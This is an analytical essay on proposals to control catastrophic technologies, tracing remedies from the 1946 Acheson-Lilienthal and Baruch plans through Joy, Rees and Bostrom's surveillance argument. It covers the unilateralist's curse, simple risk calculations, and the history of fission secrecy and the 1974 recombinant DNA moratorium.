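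The consultants first considered letting every country develop atomic energy under international inspection. They unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail. Peaceful and military work follow the same steps for much of the process, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended to do with its uranium. A single plant of one type might need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check on people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked.

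Barnard and colleagues also doubted that able people would want a job spent largely looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind the field and might not recognise a new kind of factory. These are serious objections to Joy's scheme too, because his inspectors would have had to keep up with three fast-moving fields and visit far more sites, in companies with trade secrets to protect.

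The consultants proposed changing who owned the dangerous facilities. An international Atomic Development Authority would own and mine the world's uranium and run the plants that enriched uranium or produced plutonium. It alone would research atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors. They could also generate power from "denatured" fuel, which is unsuitable for bombs until someone removes an added substance. The consultants thought it might take two or three years to turn the fuel from one such reactor into a few weapons. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* would leave most research on the uses of atomic energy open to national and private bodies.

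International ownership would make inspection much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, an inspector who finds any other mine doesn't have to work out what the uranium is for, because the mine itself is illegal. That warning would let other countries act well before anybody had built a bomb. The consultants were therefore already trying to prevent forbidden acts in 1946, although they applied this aim to governments and Bostrom extended it to individuals.

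The consultants wanted a warning early enough for other nations to respond, alone or together, but they did not draw up a list of punishments. The scheme also depended on governments' consent, since under *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* the Authority would be created only after nations had ratified its charter. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Joy quotes, wrote that the report had "found a way" to prevent a secret arms race "without resorting to armed world government".

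According to Milestone Documents' *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the report became the Truman administration's official policy in 1946. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch kept international control of uranium and dangerous plants, and inspectors to look for secret work elsewhere. He added swift and certain punishment for offences such as possessing an atomic bomb, separating bomb material illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The great powers would lose their right to veto such punishment in the Security Council. Baruch's plan is much more definite than Joy's essay, in which Joy does not say what would happen to a company that turned inspectors away.

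The Soviet Union rejected the plan partly because of the veto and partly because of the order of its steps. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, and set up controls later. The United States wanted working controls before it gave up its bombs. Acheson's committee had explained that the original plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. Soviet leaders would therefore have had to let foreigners control their uranium while their main rival might still be adding to its arsenal.

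The Americans also worried about timing. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed even to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report based on Baruch's proposals, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. Rhodes thinks Stalin would probably have refused even without the sanctions. That seems right, because a milder punishment clause would not have settled who had to disarm first.

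The 1946 proposals were stricter than Joy's towards states and gentler towards ordinary people. They could be gentler towards ordinary people because atomic bombs require uranium, which few people handle. Barnard and colleagues noted that protection would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy came from clay, iron or some other common material. Bostrom's story about a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery nearly matches that case. The surveillance of whole populations he describes follows from the materials he imagined, and Barnard and colleagues might well have reached a similar conclusion if they had assumed such common materials.

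Bostrom's global authority could still be more forceful than theirs. He suggests it might keep its own nuclear weapons to guard against states that secretly rearm.

### Other writers between Joy and Bostrom

Bostrom's early work doesn't fit the supposed trend towards coercion. In *Existential Risks*, published a year before Rees's *Our Final Century*, Bostrom (2002) proposed stronger action against states than Joy had. He imagined that a laboratory had just built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler, and that dangerous self-replicating devices would be much easier to make than defences against them. Countries would then have to limit the use of assemblers for a time and monitor compliance thoroughly. If a country refused, he argued, others should first try to persuade it and then use force or the threat of force.

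In that extreme case he called a pre-emptive strike "a responsibility that must not be abrogated". He argued that developing the technology without enough regulation would itself count as aggression, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He thought the strike should use no more force than necessary, and that it might be right to compensate the country's people, since many of them would bear little blame for their leaders' decision.

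The same paper contains gentler proposals. Bostrom suggested a public watchdog that could commission independent reviews of hazardous physics experiments, because existing reviews often relied on researchers who wanted the experiments to go ahead. He also saw a strong initial case for developing surveillance technology "as vigorously as possible", because it would help enforce regulations. He added that citizens should be able to monitor the agencies conducting the surveillance.

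The surveillance in Bostrom's 2019 paper is more intrusive than what he described in 2002, and he describes it in far more detail, but he is more reserved about whether to adopt it. In 2002 he urged governments to stay ready to use force as a last resort, whereas in 2019 he gave no overall verdict.

Richard Posner, an American federal judge known for applying economics to law, published *Catastrophe* in 2004. He wanted governments to compare the cost of preventing a disaster with its probability multiplied by the harm it would do, even when the probability was very small and uncertain. His proposals included a federal board that could block research projects that were too dangerous, new international agencies, and limits on some foreign students' access to sensitive scientific training. He also thought a serious enough threat could justify restricting civil liberties. Posner relied on the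 state much more than Rees had a year earlier, but he did not propose monitoring everyone all the time.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu wanted to change people's motives. In a 2008 article they argued that making people cleverer, with drugs or other methods, would speed up science and put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people. They therefore wanted research into moral enhancement, biomedical ways of making people more altruistic or fair. They thought there were strong reasons to make such methods compulsory if safe ones became available, because the people who most needed them would be least likely to volunteer.

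Compulsory moral enhancement is in some respects more coercive than the Panopticon, because it is meant to remove a person's murderous wish, while surveillance only stops the person from acting on it. The philosopher John Harris objected that people would lose the freedom to choose wrongly, which he thought gave good conduct its value. Persson and Savulescu's proposal was also conditional, since nobody had a treatment that would reliably do what they hoped.

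In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that voters in liberal democracies cared too little about distant people and future generations to deal with climate change, and that free societies were badly placed to stop small groups with very destructive weapons. They defended more surveillance, as well as moral education and further research on moral enhancement. Seven years before Bostrom's paper, they argued that protection against mass destruction might justify a large loss of privacy.

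Bostrom expected much less from changing people's motives. He thought it would offer "only very partial protection" unless somebody re-engineered human nature worldwide, because a few remaining attackers could be enough. This is a strong objection to a voluntary programme, and to a compulsory one that missed some people.

### How much of the progression survives

The remedies did not become steadily more coercive. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom describes much closer and more continuous supervision of ordinary people than either Joy or Rees proposed. But Rees asked for less coercion than Joy, Baruch had already demanded automatic punishment of states in 1946, and Bostrom had defended pre-emptive force before Rees's book appeared.

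The date of a proposal is therefore a poor guide to how coercive it is. The number of people who could use the dangerous technology and the amount of risk the author will accept explain more of the variation. Rees and Bostrom both thought that nearly complete safety from a lone attacker might require watching everyone. Rees preferred to accept some danger, while Bostrom described what it would take to remove it.

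## Why a structural diagnosis calls for stronger enforcement

Joy named three fields of research that he thought too dangerous to pursue freely. Bostrom instead traced the danger to "two structural properties of the contemporary world order": states cannot reliably stop individuals, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate. On this diagnosis, the world would still be in danger if researchers gave up everything on Joy's list, because somebody might invent another dangerous technology.

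Four arguments lead from the diagnosis towards stronger enforcement, based on unknown inventions, the number of people who have to hold back, honest disagreement about risk, and what individuals lose by holding back. All four are good reasons not to rely on volunteers, but much weaker reasons to think that states must watch everybody.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

A government can tailor its controls to a danger it knows about. In the United States, for example, institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess the staff who will have access to them, and federal agencies vet the same people. Bostrom sees two gaps in these rules. Somebody who fails the checks can look for a country with laxer ones. The rules also focus on samples of microbes, although information and technology increasingly matter more, because a person who can build a virus from a published sequence doesn't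 need to steal a sample.

No government can write rules like these for an invention that nobody has thought of. It would need some means of prevention that works whatever the invention turns out to be. Close surveillance is one, since police who can see what everyone is doing might notice preparations for mass murder even if the method is new.

Unlisted dangers are worth taking seriously. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives.

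Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface covered in magnesium dust, each grain protected by a thin layer of oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and keep burning with the oxygen this releases. Anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole landscape alight, and nobody would suspect this until they had learned a lot of chemistry. The story doesn't show that Earth has a similar danger, but it does show that a civilization's failure to notice a danger is poor evidence that it is safe.

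However, an unknown invention need not come as a complete surprise. Bostrom suggests imagining that the balls in his urn have different textures, which give clues to their colour before anyone draws them. A government looking for the next weapon of mass destruction would do better to watch virology than furniture design, even if it did not know what discovery to expect.

Measures other than surveillance can also provide general protection. Nielsen points out that whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on people's immune systems as well as the laws of nature. Cleaner indoor air and factories that can produce a new vaccine within weeks would therefore protect people against many pathogens that nobody has yet imagined, though not against a homemade nuclear bomb. The argument from unknown inventions supports broader protection than a list can give, but that protection could still leave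 some dangers uncovered.

### When everyone has to hold back

If a single use of a technology would be disastrous, voluntary restraint works only if everyone who could use it holds back. Suppose n people could use it, and each independently does so with probability p. The probability that everyone holds back is then (1 − p)^n. The table sets p at 0.001, so each person has a 99.9 per cent chance of holding back.

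| People who could use the technology | Chance that all hold back | Average number who break ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 86 per cent | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 37 per cent | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 per cent | 10 |

Better persuasion would probably not make up for the size of the group. For a 90 per cent chance that all 10,000 hold back, each person would have to be about 95 times less likely to break ranks. The risk also grows with time. If each person's chance of breaking ranks is 0.001 in any one year, even the group of 150 has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a breach.

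The calculation applies to governments too. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations were 99 per cent likely to control its laboratories adequately, the chance that all of them did would be about 14 per cent. This helps to explain why Bostrom wants a global authority as well as national policing.

Much depends on p, which nobody has measured. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual" of people willing to destroy civilization. If the rate were one in a million, a profession of 10,000 people would have a 99 per cent chance of containing no such person, while a world of eight billion would contain about 8,000. Restraint within a profession may therefore not fail because of malice alone, but it almost certainly would if anyone could use the technology. Carelessness and ambition are far more common than a wish to end civilization,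 so p for a profession is probably much higher than one in a million.

People also influence each other, so their decisions are rarely independent. Suppose 10,000 researchers work in 100 laboratories and always follow their laboratory's director. Only 100 decisions then matter, so with p at 0.001 the chance that everyone holds back rises from almost nothing to 90 per cent. This is a reason to confine dangerous work to a few institutions, as Bostrom would do with DNA synthesis.

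Shared pressures can also cause many breaches in the same year. Suppose 1,000 researchers never break ranks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a war or a scientific race gives each of them a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Their average reliability is the same as in the table, and the chance of a year without a breach rises from 37 to 90 per cent, but a bad year brings about ten breaches. If society could survive four breaches in a year but not five, these researchers would exceed the limit in nearly 10 per cent of years, compared with about 0.4 per cent if they acted independently.

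The risk is also much lower if society can survive a single breach. With 10,000 independent people and p at 0.001, at least one breach is almost certain, but the chance of more than 20 is only about 0.2 per cent. A society that could cope with 20 would therefore have little to fear from such a group. This makes the formula a strong argument against relying on voluntary restraint for a pathogen that could kill billions after one release, but a weaker one for a weapon that destroys a single building.

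### Honest disagreement

People may break ranks for good motives. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help others develop defences, or it might help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publication too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the result at a conference. He and his colleagues all want what is best for everyone, but his judgement alone decides whether the result becomes public.

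They call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, several people can each take an action that would affect everybody, and each of them acts if she thinks it would do more good than harm. Each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and is as likely to be too low as too high. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic person decides what happens, and her estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group.

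Suppose an action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four people and 58 per cent with five. Bostrom and colleagues imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. The chance with 20 is 97 per cent.

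Their historical examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out and published how the hydrogen bomb functioned, believing that nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication would. Another example is Joseph Rotblat, Rees's model of a responsible scientist, who realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind and told colleagues, which helped start the British bomb project.

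Bostrom and colleagues propose gentle remedies. People could share their evidence, vote or let one person decide for the group. In the example with five people, letting one person decide for the group cuts the chance of a harmful action from 58 to 16 per cent, and a majority vote cuts it to about 3 per cent. People who cannot communicate can still require a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if she estimates the benefit at more than 1, which reduces the chance of the harmful action from about 50 to 9 per cent.

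None of this requires police, but people must realise that they are in such a situation and accept a decision they think mistaken. Following national law does not solve the problem when several countries could act, because the most optimistic government will permit what the others forbid. The opposite curse arises when every member of a group can veto a plan. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group will reject too many good ideas. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council's vetoes as an example. For the same reason, a global authority that needed every state's consent might never be created, even if nearly all governments judged it worthwhile.

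Sometimes a person who defies the group is right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such actions may historically have done more good than harm. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress in most fields. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged fellow doctors to wash their hands.

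That is a fair objection to conformity as a general habit. But if Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would only have wasted some soap, so his example offers little guidance on releasing a virus that nobody can recall. A reader's comment beneath *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* suggests a sensible compromise, to think unilaterally but act multilaterally.

Existing institutions correct many of these errors. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most with rare but extreme dangers, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. Research on dangerous viruses can involve all three, so it is a good place for stricter rules that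 most other research does not need.

### Private gains and shared risks

An appeal to conscience cannot stop someone who wants to cause a disaster, because he can sign an oath and break it. It can also fail to stop people who would much prefer that nobody took the risk.

Suppose two laboratories are each considering the same hazardous experiment. A laboratory that runs it gains 3 points in prizes, grants and prestige. Each run also creates a risk that takes 2 points from each laboratory, whichever one ran it. The table gives the total for each laboratory.

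| | Laboratory B holds back | Laboratory B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2, B: 1 |
| Laboratory A goes ahead | A: 1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B waits, A gains 1 point by going ahead and nothing by waiting. If B goes ahead, A loses 1 point by going ahead too and 2 by waiting. A therefore does better by going ahead whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both run the experiment and lose 1 point each, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited. This coordination problem underlies Bostrom's doubts about appeals for caution.

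Conscience could change this result. If A's director cared about B's losses more than half as much as her own, she would hold back. If the experiment also took 2 points from each of a million strangers, caring about each of them a millionth as much as about her own laboratory would be enough. But she would have to believe that the risk was real and that holding back would reduce it, and the second is hard to believe if she expects B to publish anyway.

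A modest penalty would also work. If a funding body took away 2 points from any laboratory that ran the experiment, both would do better to hold back. If the funder caught only half of the offenders, the penalty would need to exceed 2 points for the average loss to outweigh the 1 point gained by going ahead. The funder would have to monitor only the two laboratories, not the rest of the population.

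Nielsen suggests a market version of the same idea. He regards much of safety as a public good, which markets undersupply because people benefit from it whether or not they pay. Governments could respond by taxing technologies that harm others. Nielsen acknowledges the difference between immediate and future harms, and a tax is easier to set for harm that has already happened than for a possible catastrophe. Neither a tax nor a grant condition would deter an attacker who does not expect to survive.

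### The jump to universal surveillance

These arguments establish that some dangers require rules that bind people who have not agreed to them. Many of these rules, including laboratory licences, conditions on grants and checks on buyers of certain equipment, fall well short of universal surveillance. The arguments support the High-tech Panopticon only if one also demands protection that almost never fails and covers every possible black ball.

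Bostrom makes both demands. He writes that for a pathogen that could kill billions, states would have to prevent malicious use "with virtually perfect reliability". The formula for voluntary restraint also applies to the police, and it shows why. Suppose ten people a year try to release such a pathogen, or 1,000 a century. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the police would need a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each one. A weapon that could destroy only one city at a time would leave more room for failure.

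Several imperfect safeguards can together be very reliable. If staff vetting, control of materials, tip-offs from colleagues and a rapid medical response each stopped 90 per cent of attempts, and failed independently, together they would stop 99.99 per cent. A technology like Bostrom's easy nukes could still get past nearly all of them.

The demand for complete coverage is just as important. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of the danger comes from biotechnology and that laboratory controls could prevent 90 per cent of that. They would remove 72 per cent of the total danger without anyone wearing a camera. The case for universal surveillance would then rest on how much it reduced the remaining 28 per cent, and surveillance would bring dangers of its own. A supporter could reply that 28 per cent of a risk to civilization is still enormous. But the disagreement would then be about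 how much risk to accept and what to give up to reduce it, which the structural diagnosis cannot settle.

Bostrom leaves room for that disagreement, since he calls surveillance and global governance necessary only for *general* protection.

### Acting before the invention exists

A government might do better to influence what gets invented than to watch for people who might misuse it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a paper in the PhilSci-Archive repository, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom's remedies, policing and global governance, come too late because they control how people use a dangerous technology once it has appeared. He thinks it makes more sense to direct research itself.

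Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games that show which inventions lead to which others. Researchers would assess the risks of each branch, and governments could then steer away from the worst. He compares the map to a mechanic's knowledge of cars. Finding one faulty part among tens of thousands looks hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars, but a good mechanic manages it because he has a rough mental map of how the parts work together. Ćirković accepts that a map of all technology would be extremely complex, but argues that experts have often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them.

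The comparison with a mechanic is not entirely fair, because a mechanic works on a machine that other people have already designed and repaired thousands of times, and nobody has that kind of experience with inventions that do not yet exist. Ćirković is also wrong that Bostrom mentions technology policy only once. The phrase appears again in Bostrom's list of policy implications, and he devotes a good part of a section to differential technological development.

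That section suggests that Bostrom would probably welcome better foresight, since he already asks researchers and funders to look for clues about which work is dangerous. But he would probably expect steering research only to buy time wherever destruction remains easier than defence. He also notes that studying risks can increase them by producing dangerous information, and a good guide to which technologies are black balls would help anyone who wanted to use one.

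Nielsen gives an example of how little information someone may need to work out a weapon design. The weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that there was an extremely simple way to build a crude nuclear bomb, and listed a few of the ingredients without explaining the design. A physicist who read the interview worked it out. The design still required plutonium, which is hard to get.

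Mapping does not remove the need for enforcement either. Once the map showed a dangerous branch, somebody would have to stop every laboratory and country from exploring it, and the problems of numbers, disagreement and private gain would return. Acting early would still help significantly, because far fewer people can develop a new technology than can use it once it is cheap. Monitoring 150 laboratories is much easier and much less oppressive than monitoring eight billion people.

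Ćirković also worries that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. He fears a vicious circle in which a more oppressive state radicalises more people and then needs still more surveillance.

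The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. Bostrom reasons that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent. If so, doubling it should increase the danger by a similarly small amount, and surveillance that stopped most attackers would still be worth having on these grounds. Surveillance that worked badly, however, could leave the world with more enemies and little extra protection. Ćirković presents both of his proposals as additions to Bostrom's policies and accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

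### Other explanations for the difference

Bostrom's remedy would control far more people than Joy's, and the structural diagnosis is one explanation. The terrorist attacks of 2001, cheaper surveillance, and differences in the two men's professions and the kinds of text they were writing might also have contributed.

The attacks of 11 September 2001, and the letters containing anthrax that followed, came between Joy's essay and Rees's book and clearly affected the debate. Rees used the worst terrorist attacks of the day as his measure of what one person might soon be able to do, and Bostrom notes that controls on access to pathogens became more important after the anthrax letters. But Rees, who wrote soonest after the attacks, asked for less coercion than Joy had, and Joy's later proposals, on publishing genomes and on insurance, were milder than his essay. Bostrom describes even the September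 11 attacks as "insignificantly small-scale" by the standards of his paper. The attacks may explain his interest in background checks at laboratories, but they don't adequately explain his interest in cameras on everybody.

Cheaper surveillance explains more. Bostrom says that the falling cost of cameras, data storage and computing, together with AI that can interpret video, may soon make the Panopticon affordable. Joy could hardly have proposed it as a practical system in 2000. But Bostrom's case for needing such a system does not depend on its price, which affects only whether it is possible. In his story of the easily made nuclear bomb, governments rely heavily on paid informants and police raids, which are old methods. If cameras had remained expensive, he could have reached the same diagnosis with less hope of solving the problem.

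The kind of text matters too. Joy wrote in a magazine for people who worked with technology, and he wanted to persuade them to change what they did. Bostrom wrote for an academic journal, where a philosopher can follow an assumption to an extreme conclusion without recommending it. This helps explain why he describes the Panopticon in detail but declines to endorse it. Academic writing does not always lead to harsh remedies, however, since Rees was about as mild in his paper for the Vatican conference as in his interviews and newspaper articles.

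Each man also looked first to the institutions he knew. Joy, an engineer, wanted an oath for engineers and scientists. Rees had spent his career among scientific academies and gave them an important role. Bostrom, who had no laboratory or profession of his own to reform, thought about civilization as a whole. Joy's later suggestion of using insurance to price the risk of catastrophe fits the pattern, since he had become a venture capitalist by then. Three authors are too few, though, to separate the effect of profession from that of personality. The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority is a counterexample, since a physicist and several businessmen helped to write it.

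Comparing Bostrom's proposals with each other is a better test, because his profession stays the same, and within the 2019 paper so do the date and the kind of text. When he discusses dangers from biotechnology, he suggests licences, staff checks and closer tracking of equipment. When he asks what would protect civilization from any black ball, he arrives at universal surveillance and a global authority. His 2025 proposal for advanced AI, again a single technology, relied mostly on shareholders and existing law. The range of dangers he is trying to cover therefore seems to explain how broad his remedy is better than the other four explanations do.

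His 2002 paper is a partial exception, because in it he defended a pre-emptive attack over a single technology, the nanotechnological assembler. But the attack would be against a government that refused to control its assemblers. The danger from one known technology can justify severe force against the few who possess it, but a state has a reason to watch its whole population when the danger might come from anyone, by any means.

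## What voluntary restraint by researchers has achieved

Researchers have tried several times since 1939 to hold back their own work, or at least its results. Physicists tried to keep nuclear fission secret, molecular biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments, and influenza researchers stopped work on a virus they had made more contagious. Scientists have since urged each other not to edit the genes of future children and not to build mirror-image bacteria, and in 2026 AI companies paused some of their training. Voluntary restraint worked better in some of these cases than its critics acknowledge, but people who controlled journals or money usually helped.

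### Keeping fission secret

According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Leo Szilard suggested in 1935, when physicists still had little to hide, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They also suspected him of wanting money because he had taken out a patent, but the patent was his only means of controlling how people used his ideas.

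The question became urgent in January 1939, when news of uranium fission reached New York. If each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, the reaction could spread and give off enormous energy. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men believed they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a possibility he considered unlikely and Szilard by assuming that the chain reaction would happen.

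Szilard needed very few people to agree, because only two groups were then doing the crucial experiment, one at Columbia and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might have to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they decided to. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy. When no cable had come after several weeks, the French group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea and published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

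The Columbia group had independently found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority, and he asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. Szilard's friends then worked out a better scheme, which the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled to Paris at the end of March. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but editors would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a laboratory in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr joined although he doubted the plan would work.

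Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact whose only known backers were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If somebody else published first, the French could lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought that private manuscripts would reach Germany anyway. An American news release had wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had announced their discovery, so the discovery no longer seemed secret.

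These reasons made sense for one laboratory, but the result was bad for almost everyone. In April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, told their governments about the possibility of a chain reaction, and the governments began to support research on it.

The campaign did much better in 1940. Szilard withheld his paper about how a reactor might work. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one predicting that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for fission, later named plutonium. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could slow them in a reactor without stopping the reaction. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked.

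German physicists later measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is a guess, because the Germans might have disbelieved the figure or failed to build a reactor for other reasons. But publication probably could not have helped the Allies as much as it might have helped Germany.

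Szilard had hoped the American government would impose secrecy, but at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. In June two Berkeley researchers published the first step towards making plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless ones for publication and showed the others only to a limited group. Within weeks, as Weart describes it, Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research, about 18 months before the United States entered the war.

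Bostrom's complaint that scientific self-censorship has been half-hearted fits the spring of 1939 but not the summer of 1940. By then France was falling, and physicists who would have objected six months earlier felt practically at war. Breit also needed only a few editors to cooperate, since nearly all important American physics papers went through the *Physical Review*. He promised authors he would eventually publish their work with its original date, so they would keep the credit.

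Even so, the physicists held back only publication and continued the research that led to the atomic bomb. *The Smyth Report*, the American government's 1945 account of the project, credits a small group of foreign-born physicists with the early attempts at secrecy. It includes Fermi in that group, although he had opposed secrecy and was outvoted.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

The moratorium of 1974 grew out of one planned experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the work from one of Berg's students and called Berg to object. Pollack feared that the virus's genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other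 scientists and postponed that part of the experiment.

By the summer of 1973 other researchers had spliced genes and inserted them into *E. coli*, so Berg's own restraint was no longer enough. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. He and six colleagues met for a day in April 1974. In July they asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) or to DNA from other viruses.

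The group also called for an international conference early the next year and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines. Researchers could therefore expect to wait only a short time before a public body took over.

The pause lasted about seven months. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, found no known violation, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so these accounts show only that nobody heard of a breach. Still, researchers in such a competitive field would have had little reason to run a forbidden experiment they could not publish.

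About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had helped to launch the moratorium, now wanted to end it without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, argued for using microbes too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about their legal liability for accidents and suggested that government agencies might take control. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach agreement themselves. The next day they voted to resume work under safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final statement.

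An NIH committee adopted that statement almost immediately as interim rules for laboratories with NIH funding. The full guidelines of 1976 matched each type of experiment with physical precautions, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and with a suitably weakened strain of bacteria. One category required a strain of which, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Members of Congress introduced about 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law. NIH could enforce the guidelines without a law because it funded most of the work and could withdraw the money. Companies that did not depend on NIH funding generally followed the guidelines too.

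Cook-Deegan describes how NIH and the universities dealt with people who broke the rules, or seemed to:

- **Charles Thomas**, a Harvard biologist, openly called the dangers imaginary but followed the guidelines anyway. NIH suspended his grants for recombinant DNA work for five months because of missing paperwork.
- **Axel Ullrich and Peter Seeburg**, at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat genes in early 1977 using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Ullrich destroyed his bacteria and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. Investigators took no further action, although a federal judge later questioned how much they had uncovered.
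- **Martin Cline**, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he also had to show the report on his conduct to anyone reviewing his proposals for similar research.

These penalties came after the voluntary pause, so fear of them cannot fully explain why it held. Cook-Deegan thinks researchers were at first worried about the hazard, and later realised that they could lose public trust if there were a breach. They also wanted to avoid legislation. *Trust in Science*, an article on the ethics of gene editing, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers feared "crippling restrictions on molecular biology" if the public debated their work.

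### Was Asilomar too cautious, or too narrow?

Within a few years, experience suggested that the danger from most of these experiments was very small, and NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978. Critics can reasonably say that researchers lost time and money on needless precautions. The guidelines could even make work less safe. Ullrich's approved plasmid was technically inferior to the forbidden one and turned out to be less safe.

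Fredrickson, who directed NIH while it was writing the guidelines, objects to judging the conference by what scientists learned later. He is right that a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small. But the small danger limits what we can learn from the case about more serious threats. If one careless laboratory had secretly broken the moratorium, it would probably have done no harm, and we would still count the moratorium as a success.

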